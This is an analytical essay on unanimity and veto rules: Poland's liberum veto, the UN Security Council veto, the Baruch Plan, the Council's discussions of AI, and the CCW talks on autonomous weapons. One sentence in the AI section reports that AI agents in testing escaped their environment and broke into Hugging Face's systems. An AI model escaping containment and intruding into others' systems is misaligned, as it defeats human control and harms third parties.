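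A strict count of formal vetoes would be lower than 22. The sessions of 1738, 1740, 1746 and 1748 each ran the normal length of about six weeks and ended without passing any laws. In 1746 the opposition dragged out the debates and then objected to continuing by candlelight. The last four failures, between 1758 and 1762, came much sooner, after ten, eight, six and four days.

The choice of count makes little difference to the reign of Augustus III. In 30 years, only the session of 1736 passed any laws.

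### Who used the veto

Of the 28 disruptions Jędruch counts, he attributes 11 to Russia, seven each to Prussia and France, and three to everyone else. Responsibility was harder to divide than these figures suggest. Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* dates Russia's first known attempt to break up a Sejm to 1718. Before then, Russia had generally wanted sessions to succeed so that they would approve its alliance with Poland and the return of Augustus II to the throne.

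After the attempt in 1718 failed, Russia changed its methods. It supported magnates who had quarrelled with the king, spread rumours that he planned to rule as an absolute monarch, and hired deputies to break up sessions. In a year when the Sejm met, Russia spent about 20,000 roubles on bribes, as well as furs and jewels. From 1720 a series of treaties committed Prussia to help keep Poland weak. Kosińska describes Prussia as the junior partner, which supplied money and helped to hide Russia's part. If she is right, Russia was involved in some of the seven disruptions that Jędruch attributes to Prussia.

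France, Austria and Prussia had been bribing influential senators since the later seventeenth century, mostly to sway the Sejm's decisions. Kosińska writes that breaking up sessions was not yet an aim in itself. France began trying to break them up only in 1729, because it hoped to put its own candidate on the Polish throne. Kosińska finds that Austria apparently never paid deputies to end sessions, although it welcomed the failures of 1730 and 1732, but Malinowski lists it among the powers that did pay.

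Poles also broke up sessions for private reasons. In 1702 Kazimierz Pac ended one after the king passed him over for an office. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, who led the movement for reform, broke up a session because they feared it would cancel a division of estates from which they had profited. Stanisław Poniatowski, who became king two years later and tried to make the Sejm work, broke up the session of 1762 over a disputed grant of nobility.

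Foreign bribery did not always succeed. Russia and Prussia failed to stop the sessions of 1718, 1724 and 1726. By the 1724 session, Augustus II had settled his dispute with the army's commanders, who might otherwise have helped Russia and Prussia. In 1726 the two countries' envoys failed to cooperate. Bribery seems to have worked best when a powerful Polish faction already wanted the session to fail.

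### Ways round the veto

The most important way around the veto was a confederation, a league that nobles formed to pursue a political aim. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority, so Poland-Lithuania could suspend the veto in emergencies, even though it treated the veto as fundamental. When a deputy broke up the Sejm of 1696, the others revived it almost immediately by forming a confederation. The country was under a confederation for nearly 15 years between 1702 and 1717.

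The Silent Sejm of 1717 avoided the veto in another way, by approving in a single day laws that Augustus II and his opponents had agreed on in advance. Augustus had been fighting a confederation of nobles who wanted his Saxon troops out of Poland, and the two sides had negotiated for months. The laws created Poland's first permanent army budget, limited the independence of the army's commanders and restricted the regional assemblies.

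Many histories describe a hall surrounded by Russian soldiers, with a Russian envoy forbidding anyone to speak. Perłakowski rejects this account. He says the negotiators had shut the envoy out of their final meetings, and the session was not entirely silent, since its speaker gave speeches and deputies vetoed some resolutions. He considers the session the most important reform of the period. However, its laws also weakened the equal standing that non-Catholic nobles had held since 1573, and the veto did not protect this religious minority.

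The king could also consult the Senate's councils, which decided by majority. They dealt with the army, diplomacy and finance when the Sejm was paralysed, and local officials carried out their decisions. The Sejm still had to approve these decisions, but the king chose when the councils met and what they discussed, so a veto meant to restrain him left more business to a body he could manage.

In 1764 reformers limited the veto while Russia's long-serving ambassador was ill and his replacement was inexperienced. Catherine the Great later forced Poland to sign a treaty that restored it. In 1773 a deputy, Tadeusz Reytan, used the veto to try to stop the Sejm from forming a confederation and approving the first partition of Poland. This time Russia demanded that the Sejm ignore the veto and threatened to abolish the whole state if it did not. Kosińska calls this perhaps the only time a deputy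 used the veto in line with its ideology, as one honest man among people who had been bribed or frightened.

The veto was therefore strongest when a foreign army supported it, and it did not protect the one deputy who most deserved protection. The constitution of 3 May 1791 legally abolished it. Reformers passed the constitution while Russia was at war with Turkey, and Russian troops invaded the next year.

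### What the failed sessions cost

Malinowski used rye prices to estimate how much damage the failed sessions did. If rye is cheap in Cracow and expensive in Gdańsk, merchants will carry it north until the price difference no longer covers the cost of the trade. The gap between two cities' prices is therefore a rough measure of the cost of trading between them. A working Sejm could reduce this cost by setting the same taxes everywhere, standardising measures and punishing landlords who charged illegal tolls.

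He used prices from 1505 to 1772 to compare 15 pairs of cities among Gdańsk, Warsaw, Cracow, Lublin, Lviv and Königsberg with six pairs in the neighbouring Holy Roman Empire, among Augsburg, Leipzig, Munich and Breslau. The Polish price gaps grew relative to those in the Empire between the years before 1660 and the years after 1669, when the veto entered the fundamental laws.

Malinowski also looked at individual years and found that each extra day the Sejm spent in a completed session was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the next year's price gap. He estimates that a typical completed session, which lasted 50 days, reduced trading costs by about 35%, although compounding the daily effect gives about 30% (0.993⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70). Each additional area of the economy that the Sejm regulated was associated with a fall of 6% to 9% in the price gap, and uniform taxes and standard measures seem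 to have helped most.

These estimates could be wrong for several reasons. The Empire's parliament began to sit permanently in 1663, so the comparison between the two countries reflects both Poland's decline and an improvement in the Empire. Poland also gave up its claim to the region around Königsberg in 1657, which could have widened that city's price gaps regardless of what the Sejm did. However, Malinowski finds a similar pattern when he examines each Polish pair separately. His figures for war deaths do not show where people died, but the effect remains when he looks only at years of peace.

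It is hardest to show that failed sessions caused the wider gaps. Vetoes were no more common when rye was expensive than when it was cheap, which suggests that bad harvests did not cause both. They were more common late in a king's reign, when quarrels over the succession revived, and Malinowski uses this timing to separate the effect of the Sejm from other causes. This assumes that people could tell roughly when a king would die. A coming succession might also have worried merchants directly. The effect is probably real, but 30% or 35% is a rough guess at its size.

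The study measures how much a parliament that passed nothing harmed trade. A 60% quota that stopped only some bills would have done less harm.

### The case for the veto

The blog post *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes Calhoun's use of Poland as an example. He wrote that Poland's government lasted more than two centuries, including the period of the country's "greatest power and renown", and that it fell because ruthless neighbours gained control over the election of its kings.

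Calhoun's dates do not support his argument. Poland did elect its kings for more than two centuries, but deputies first used the veto to end a session in 1652, and it was part of the fundamental laws for only 122 years. The post adds that a map from 1648, four years before the first veto, shows an enormous Poland.

He was right that neighbours interfered with the elections. Swedish troops imposed one king in 1704, and a Russian corps of 60,000 imposed another in 1733. But the veto made interference easier. From about 1729 the foreign powers with an interest in Poland wanted every session of the Sejm to fail, so that nothing would change before Augustus II died and they could fight over his successor. Attempts to enlarge the army failed in one Sejm after another between 1738 and 1748, and without taxes for an army the country would find it hard to defend its elections.

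Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, makes a better defence of Poland's institutions as a whole, arguing that they protected the nobles' freedom and property, allowed different religions and opinions, and restrained the king. This was an achievement when many European monarchs were gaining power over their subjects.

However, these institutions protected only a tenth of the population. Serfs had no veto, and townsmen could do little more than watch the debates or lobby a deputy. When the Sejm stopped working, the regional assemblies took over much of its business, and magnates dominated most of them unchallenged. The magnates raised rents and tightened serfdom, which bound peasants to their landlords. Here too, blocking new laws let power shift to the magnates while the constitution stayed the same.

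A narrower version of the defence survives this objection. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, build a model in which people fight over a government because whoever controls it can persecute the rest. In a society with little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes this danger. Such a veto would have covered a decision to seize a nobleman's land or punish him for his religion. The liberum veto also covered roads, coinage and the army's pay, and the model gives no reason for a veto over those matters.

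### Why the state collapsed

The Sejm also needed general agreement before 1652 and usually reached it, so the veto alone does not easily explain its later failures. Something else must have changed. Dankowski blames the nobles for becoming short-sighted and losing their sense of public duty. Lewandowska-Malec, reviewing his book, finds this analysis shallow, and it does not explain why the nobles' attitudes changed.

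Malinowski proposes a different answer in *Incredible commitment* (2025). He uses senators' family trees to trace how a small group of families became an oligarchy. In his account, as these families grew more powerful, they needed the state less, so they had less reason to preserve it. They could not credibly promise to keep political agreements, which made agreements harder to reach. A stronger king might have settled their disputes, but the nobles had limited the king's power too much.

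This fits the timing better than the veto alone, because it explains why people who had once compromised stopped doing so. It also explains why the Czartoryskis could support reform and still wreck a session to keep their estates. But family trees are better evidence of who held office than of why a particular deputy ended a session, and some of those deputies were working for Russia.

The magnates' power over their followers also had limits. *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler) includes a study of Karol Radziwiłł, the richest man in the country. His many followers among the lesser nobles expected him to defend their ideals of liberty and equality, and they pushed him into joining a rebellion against Russia that had little chance of success.

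Sweden's parliament, by comparison, took control from the king in 1719 and adopted majority voting over the next few years, partly because it had too much business to manage otherwise. It passed laws and governed, but majority rule did not prevent a long economic decline or stop a king from seizing back much of its power in 1772. Sweden survived as a country, though it did not have neighbours on every side, as Poland did.

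I think the unanimity rule was the main cause of the Sejm's paralysis but contributed less to the partitions. Foreign bribery probably explains less of the early failures than of the later ones, since the powers that paid senators in the seventeenth century mostly wanted to influence the Sejm rather than wreck it. Oligarchy explains why so many Poles were willing to break up its sessions, but under majority rule most of them would have needed far more support to do so. Abolishing the veto in 1791 did not save a country whose neighbours were ready to invade. It might have helped in the 1730s, when there was still time to build an army.

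### Quotas short of unanimity

*The Liberum Veto*, an article about the European Union and NATO, warns that their unanimity requirements give Moscow the same kind of opening it had in Poland. The comparison is fair for bribery and pressure. But a Polish deputy who blocked one decision also cancelled all the others, which a member state's veto does not do.

The comparison is weaker for a 60% or two-thirds rule, which is much harder to exploit through bribery. Suppose a foreign government wants to stop an AI safety bill in the 100-seat assembly. It offers a bribe to every member who supports the bill, and each has an independent 5% chance of accepting.

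| Quota | Votes to buy if nobody opposes the bill | Chance of success | Votes to buy if 30 members already oppose it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | Almost none | 20 | Almost none |
| 60 | 41 | Almost none | 11 | Less than 0.1% |
| 67 | 34 | Almost none | 4 | 47% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 0 | The bill fails anyway |

Under unanimity, bribery will almost certainly defeat even a bill that everyone likes. The two-thirds rule is safe when support is overwhelming, but not when 30 members already oppose the bill, because the foreign government then needs to bribe only four more. With a quota of 60, bribery has almost no chance of working in either case. A supermajority rule is therefore vulnerable to foreign bribery mainly when honest opposition is already close to a blocking minority.

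Poland gives no direct evidence about such rules, because the Sejm moved between general agreement and the majority decisions of a confederation and never settled on a rule in between. A two-thirds rule would have defeated Pac in 1702 unless many deputies had joined him. It might not have defeated the Potockis, the family who led the opposition to army reform in the 1740s, because they had a large following. But even if they had blocked the army bill, the Sejm could still have passed its other laws.

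## The veto in the UN Security Council

Every deputy in the Polish parliament had a veto. In the United Nations (UN) Security Council, only the five permanent members have one: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise military force, and its decisions can bind every member state.

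Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any substantive decision, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution, so a permanent member must vote against a resolution to veto it. Any seven members can also defeat a resolution by not voting for it, which gives the elected members a collective veto if seven of them act together.

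| Decision | What it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on a matter of substance | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or any seven members |
| Procedural decision | 9 of 15 votes | Any seven members |
| Presidential statement (a formal text agreed without a vote) | No objection from any member | Any member |
| Amendment to the Charter | Approval and ratification by 129 of 193 states, with all five permanent members ratifying | Any permanent member, or any 65 states |

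### Why the founders chose five vetoes

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave every member of its Council a veto. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit research organisation Security Council Report, describes how this led to gridlock. The League had also faltered without the United States, which never joined. The UN's founders therefore wanted fewer vetoes than the League had, but also a way to give the strongest states a reason to take part. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on the veto formula at Yalta in February 1945.

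Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference later that year. Some objected that it violated the equality of sovereign states, and that a fixed list of permanent members would not adapt as power shifted. Several wanted to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto, but the major powers refused. Tom Connally, a US senator, tore up his copy of the draft Charter after telling the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would have torn up the Charter too.

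### The record since 1946

By the end of 2025 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and later Russia cast 155, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The official records do not show who cast the other two, which came in private votes on choosing a Secretary-General.

Until 1965 the Soviet Union used the veto often and the United States never did, because most UN members leaned towards the West. As former colonies joined, the majority shifted away from the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has since used it more than any other country, most often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989.

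Vetoes have become more common again. They stopped 30 draft resolutions between 1990 and 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 between 2015 and 2024, or 3.7 a year.

Fourteen of those 37 drafts concerned the civil war in Syria. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined ten of those vetoes. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. Each time a draft failed, the Council's position stayed the same while the war continued, which favored the Syrian government and its ally Russia over civilians.

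In one part of the Syrian case, a veto threatened to stop existing aid deliveries. UN agencies were bringing aid across Syria's borders under a Council authorisation that expired unless members renewed it. Russia vetoed a renewal in July 2022, and the Council then agreed on terms that Russia would accept. Because the authorisation would lapse by default, the members who wanted aid to continue had to bargain with Russia.

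### Threats that never reach a vote

A permanent member can often get sponsors to weaken or drop a draft by threatening to veto it. Diplomats call this a "pocket" or "hidden" veto. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which such threats, open or implied, prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

A pocket veto can also push action outside the Council. In 1999 NATO countries intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because they expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. Polish nobles had similarly formed confederations to get around their own veto.

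The total of 320 vetoes understates how much the veto blocks, because a draft leaves a written record only if its sponsors formally circulate it, which they usually do when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report suggests that an independent institute record each veto threat, who made it and what the draft would have done. Sponsors do sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, and Russia complains that many vetoes result from tactical struggles in which one side wants to make the other look bad. Some of the rise in vetoes since 2015 may therefore come from sponsors being more willing to force a vote.

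### Which minority does it protect?

The oldest defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it. At San Francisco, the sponsoring governments argued that nobody could expect the permanent members to act on "a decision in which they had not concurred". Acting on such a decision might have required the permanent members to send their own soldiers.

The veto also keeps the Council from ordering action against one of its five permanent members. If nine members voted to use force against Russia or the United States without a veto to stop them, either nobody would carry out the order or the Council would have started a war between nuclear powers. The formula *a*/(*a*+*b*) gives a quota of all 15 votes for a council of 15 if wrongly ordering such a war would do at least 14 times as much damage as wrongly holding back.

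This is a good argument for a veto over enforcement against a great power, but it applies to only some of the 320 vetoes. It doesn't apply to vetoes of new members, because admitting a country to the UN was very unlikely to start a world war. During the Cold War, 37 of the Soviet Union's 96 vetoes kept countries out of the UN, and Communist China's first veto, in 1972, blocked Bangladesh's admission.

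The claim that the veto protects a persistent minority is partly true. In the UN's early years, the Soviet Union could expect to lose vote after vote, and after decolonisation so could the United States on some subjects. But these were two of the most powerful states in the world, and they often used the veto on behalf of others. Between 1974 and 1981 the United States, Britain and France together vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. The three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. Their vetoes shielded a government that represented a white minority and ruled a black majority with no vote at home or in the Council.

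In June 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. It objected that the text did not condemn Hamas for the attacks of October 2023, according to Global Issues' *Security Council's veto power is 'poster child' of global gridlock, says Baerbock*. A defender of the veto could also argue that it protects Israel, a small state that is often outvoted at the UN. But any such protection depends on having a powerful ally, which most small states and stateless peoples lack.

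Russia also argues, much as Calhoun did, that a veto compels members to compromise. Sometimes it does. Despite many vetoes on southern Africa, the Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in 1966 and 1968, and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. But a permanent member that is content with the default can refuse every offer, as Russia could for years over most of the Syrian drafts.

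### Attempts to limit the veto

Abolishing the veto would require an amendment under Article 108 of the Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly would have to approve it, and two thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Council, would have to ratify it. Any of the five can therefore block the change. Reformers have mostly tried to bypass the veto or make using it more embarrassing.

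The most ambitious attempt to get around the veto is Uniting for Peace, a resolution the General Assembly passed in 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. It lets nine Council members send a blocked matter to an emergency session of the Assembly. This counts as a procedural decision, so no veto applies. The Assembly can then make recommendations by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot bind states as the Council can. The Council last used the procedure in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Assembly deplored the invasion, but Russia continued the war. The Assembly also recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, set up in 2023.

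In April 2022 the Assembly also adopted Resolution 76/262, at Liechtenstein's initiative. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now meet within ten working days to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The resolution doesn't require the member to explain itself, though every member that has cast a veto since then has spoken. Security Council Report finds that the debates have improved accountability but not reduced the use of the veto.

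Other reformers have asked for voluntary restraint. France and Mexico propose that the permanent members give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support them. A separate code of conduct asks all Council members not to vote against credible action to prevent or end atrocities. It has 130 supporters, just over two thirds of the UN's members. France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, but neither has cast a veto for decades. China, Russia and the United States have not joined either pledge.

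Article 27(3) of the Charter already limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but states seldom comply. Members abstained under this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 failures to do so between 1952 and 1990. The rule does not cover sanctions or force, and members can argue over whether a conflict is a "dispute". Several states say Russia should have abstained when it vetoed drafts on its own invasion of Ukraine. Reviving the rule would help to separate a state's defence of its own conduct from its judgment about peace, but the Council would have to agree on when it applies.

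### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed removing the veto only for decisions to punish states that broke a treaty on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented the plan to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission.

Under the American plan, an international agency would run the plants that produced nuclear fuel, and license and inspect other nuclear activities. A treaty would define violations, and no country could veto the punishment for them. Five days after the Americans presented it, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, offered a plan that banned atomic weapons first. The Americans refused to give up their bombs until adequate controls existed.

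The two sides moved closer on international inspections. In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, persuaded Stalin to add permanent international control to the Soviet proposals, after the Americans criticised its absence. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority decisions for the inspectors' work. But Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto over punishment, and said removing it would undermine the Council and contradict the Charter.

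American inflexibility made agreement harder. That December, Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands privately objected to it. Baruch still won the final vote on 30 December ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted it.

The Soviet Union had some reason to fear majority rule. According to a 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, the Soviets complained that the agency would be an international trust under American control, because the United States could always count on a majority. The Commission's vote of ten to none lent this complaint some support.

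Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the United States continued to develop its arsenal while the talks stalled. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. The veto kept the Council from adopting the American plan and left the default in place, which was an arms race.

It is much less clear that the veto caused the arms race. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that his interest in the talks does not mean he thought agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Without a veto, the Council could have endorsed the plan by majority vote, but the Soviet Union could still have refused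 to sign the treaty or admit inspectors.

### What the Council has done on AI

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States organised another in December 2024, and South Korea organised the first open debate on AI in September 2025.

By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The statement committed the Council to taking scientific advances into account more systematically. Early drafts applied this to peacekeeping, early warning and conflict prevention, but one member had that passage removed. Any of the 15 members could have done so, because a presidential statement needs everyone's agreement. In 2021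 Estonia dropped a draft statement on cybersecurity after private talks showed that members disagreed about how international law applied and whether the Council would interfere with the General Assembly's work.

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told ambassadors that the race between AI companies resulted from their own choices. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke.

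The permanent members disagreed about how to govern AI. France called for a global system of governance, and Britain argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and governments to hold international talks by consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. China's ambassador called for more international cooperation. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, as Klare (2025) recounts in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

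*Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper from the same New York University centre, concludes that creating a dedicated AI body or agenda item would require more consensus among the permanent members than exists. The centre argues that the Council mostly has the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. It recommends regular briefings and wider use of existing expert bodies, and expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulating it.

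The Council has since taken a small step in this direction. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). At a Council debate six days later, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to verify their risks. But Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he pointed to two other UN bodies to build that cooperation: a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to every country. The General Assembly had set up both in 2025.

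### A veto or a lack of will?

A veto and a lack of political will can look the same, because in both cases nothing passes. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a proposal had the nine votes it needed. The Gaza ceasefire proposal had 14, so the American veto decided the result.

AI proposals have not shown that kind of support. None of the vetoes that led to Assembly debates under Resolution 76/262 by the end of 2025 concerned AI. When Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI that December, only three of the Council's other 14 members joined it (France, Denmark and Greece). The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. More members might have supported a resolution than signed the statement, and some may have kept quiet because they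 expected the United States to block anything stronger, a kind of pocket veto that would be hard to detect.

The missing agenda item is better evidence of weak will. Adding an agenda item is a procedural decision, so nine members could do it even if all five permanent members objected. The consensus described as necessary in the New York University paper is a political requirement here, not a legal one. Members may still prefer to wait, since a standing item would achieve little if the leading AI powers refused to cooperate.

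Removing the veto would help most where the Council could act without the state that objects. For example, UN agencies could deliver aid to Syrians without Russian help. An order to limit the training of advanced AI models is closer to the Baruch Plan, because the United States and China would have to enforce it on their own companies. Even if nine members could pass such an order over American opposition, they would have no practical way to make the United States comply.

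The United States and China have nonetheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the Council. The veto does not prevent an agreement that both governments want. It would matter more if the Council tried to punish a third country, backed by a permanent member, for a dangerous use of AI.

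## The consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have discussed restricting lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. These are the main talks on such weapons, and 128 states have a veto in them, compared with five in the UN Security Council. A lethal autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without further action by its operator. For example, a drone might search an area for tanks and strike whatever it recognises as one.

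Separate protocols to the convention set the rules on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the countries that join it. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. It had 111 parties by May 2026.

The parties decide by consensus, so a country can dislike a text and still let it through. According to the United Nations record of a 2006 conference, a delegation "did not join the consensus" on a text about leftover explosives because it thought the text did too little for civilians, but it did not oppose the text's adoption.

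Procedural decisions also need consensus, which gives an objector more ways to obstruct. At a November 2025 conference on the convention's landmine protocol, the parties never took up their agenda because they lacked consensus, according to the United Nations report of the conference.

### Thirteen years of talks

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held their first meeting on them in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. By the review conference of December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States and India were among those that opposed this, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of expert meetings in 2022.

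In 2023 the parties slightly expanded the experts' task, asking them to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could draft parts of an agreement but not decide whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how support grew as the text was drafted. In September 2025, 42 states said the text was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

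The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, moved faster. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the parties to complete the experts' text with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026 a stronger call to move to negotiations passed 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

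The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It advises states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and to be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. It also rules out blaming a machine for what it does. But the experts could not agree on what to prohibit, and the final text left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, despite wide support for it. Earlier in the year, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegates kept deleting paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understated the progress states had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

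### The review conference of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. The parties met all week but never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count of supporters by the middle of the week. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77% of its members. A two-thirds rule would have required 86 votes and a three-quarters rule 96, so their support would have been enough under either. The count may slightly overstate support, because some states may have found it easy to endorse a treaty they expected others to block, and supporting a treaty in principle is easier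 than agreeing on its text. Even so, the opponents were well short of the votes needed to block a proposal under any ordinary supermajority rule.

The United States set out its objections in a paper before the conference. It wanted a non-binding document that states could apply at once and revise as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also maintains that existing law is enough.

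Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft mandate changed over the last two days. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, objectors had bracketed all its main parts and suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was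 gone. The parties adopted this weaker mandate at the end of the night.

### A step forward or a collapse?

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", but she also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) says the Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed. As the talks ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

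The adopted text supports parts of both accounts. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper article based on the final document, compares that text with the proposals under discussion.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
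| Compromise proposal at the conference | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted text | An instrument whose legal status is still open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts' task has grown from collecting elements for an instrument to writing one and recommending whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The United States accepted an earlier deadline than it wanted and left open a question it had hoped to close. Løvold's conclusion that the Americans and Russians got what they sought is therefore slightly too strong.

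The experts must adopt their report by consensus, and the parties also need consensus to turn the instrument into a protocol, so any member can block a binding rule at either stage. The parties have left a treaty possible without requiring anyone to work towards one. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate but a clear defeat for the 98 states.

The talks also count against Calhoun's expectation that a veto makes everyone compromise. The majority made most of the concessions because it needed an agreement and its opponents did not.

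### What happened in the meantime

Work on autonomous weapons continued during the talks. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. ABC News describes more limited use, citing activists who report that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not yet spread widely. Much of the AI that armies use in Ukraine, Gaza and elsewhere helps people choose targets and leaves the final decision to them. The exact number of fully autonomous attacks is hard to establish, partly because a drone that picks its own target can look just like one with a pilot.

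The Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), and the United States would largely leave each country to control its own weapons under existing humanitarian law. The experts' report is not due until 2028, so armies will have about two more years to buy and deploy such weapons before the parties decide whether to restrict them.

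The default is therefore changing during the talks. A ban in 2014 would mostly have kept countries from adopting weapons they did not yet have, as the ban on blinding lasers did, but a ban in 2028 may require them to give up weapons they have bought and trained soldiers to use. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group of experts, warned in March 2026 that technology could overtake states if they waited. He also expected them to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, ThePrint reported.

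### The case for consensus

Supporters of the consensus rule argue that a treaty without the main military powers would cover few of the weapons that matter. Japan, for instance, told the UN in 2024 that rules need the participation of the countries with the most advanced technology. The objection is serious for Japan because a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours free.

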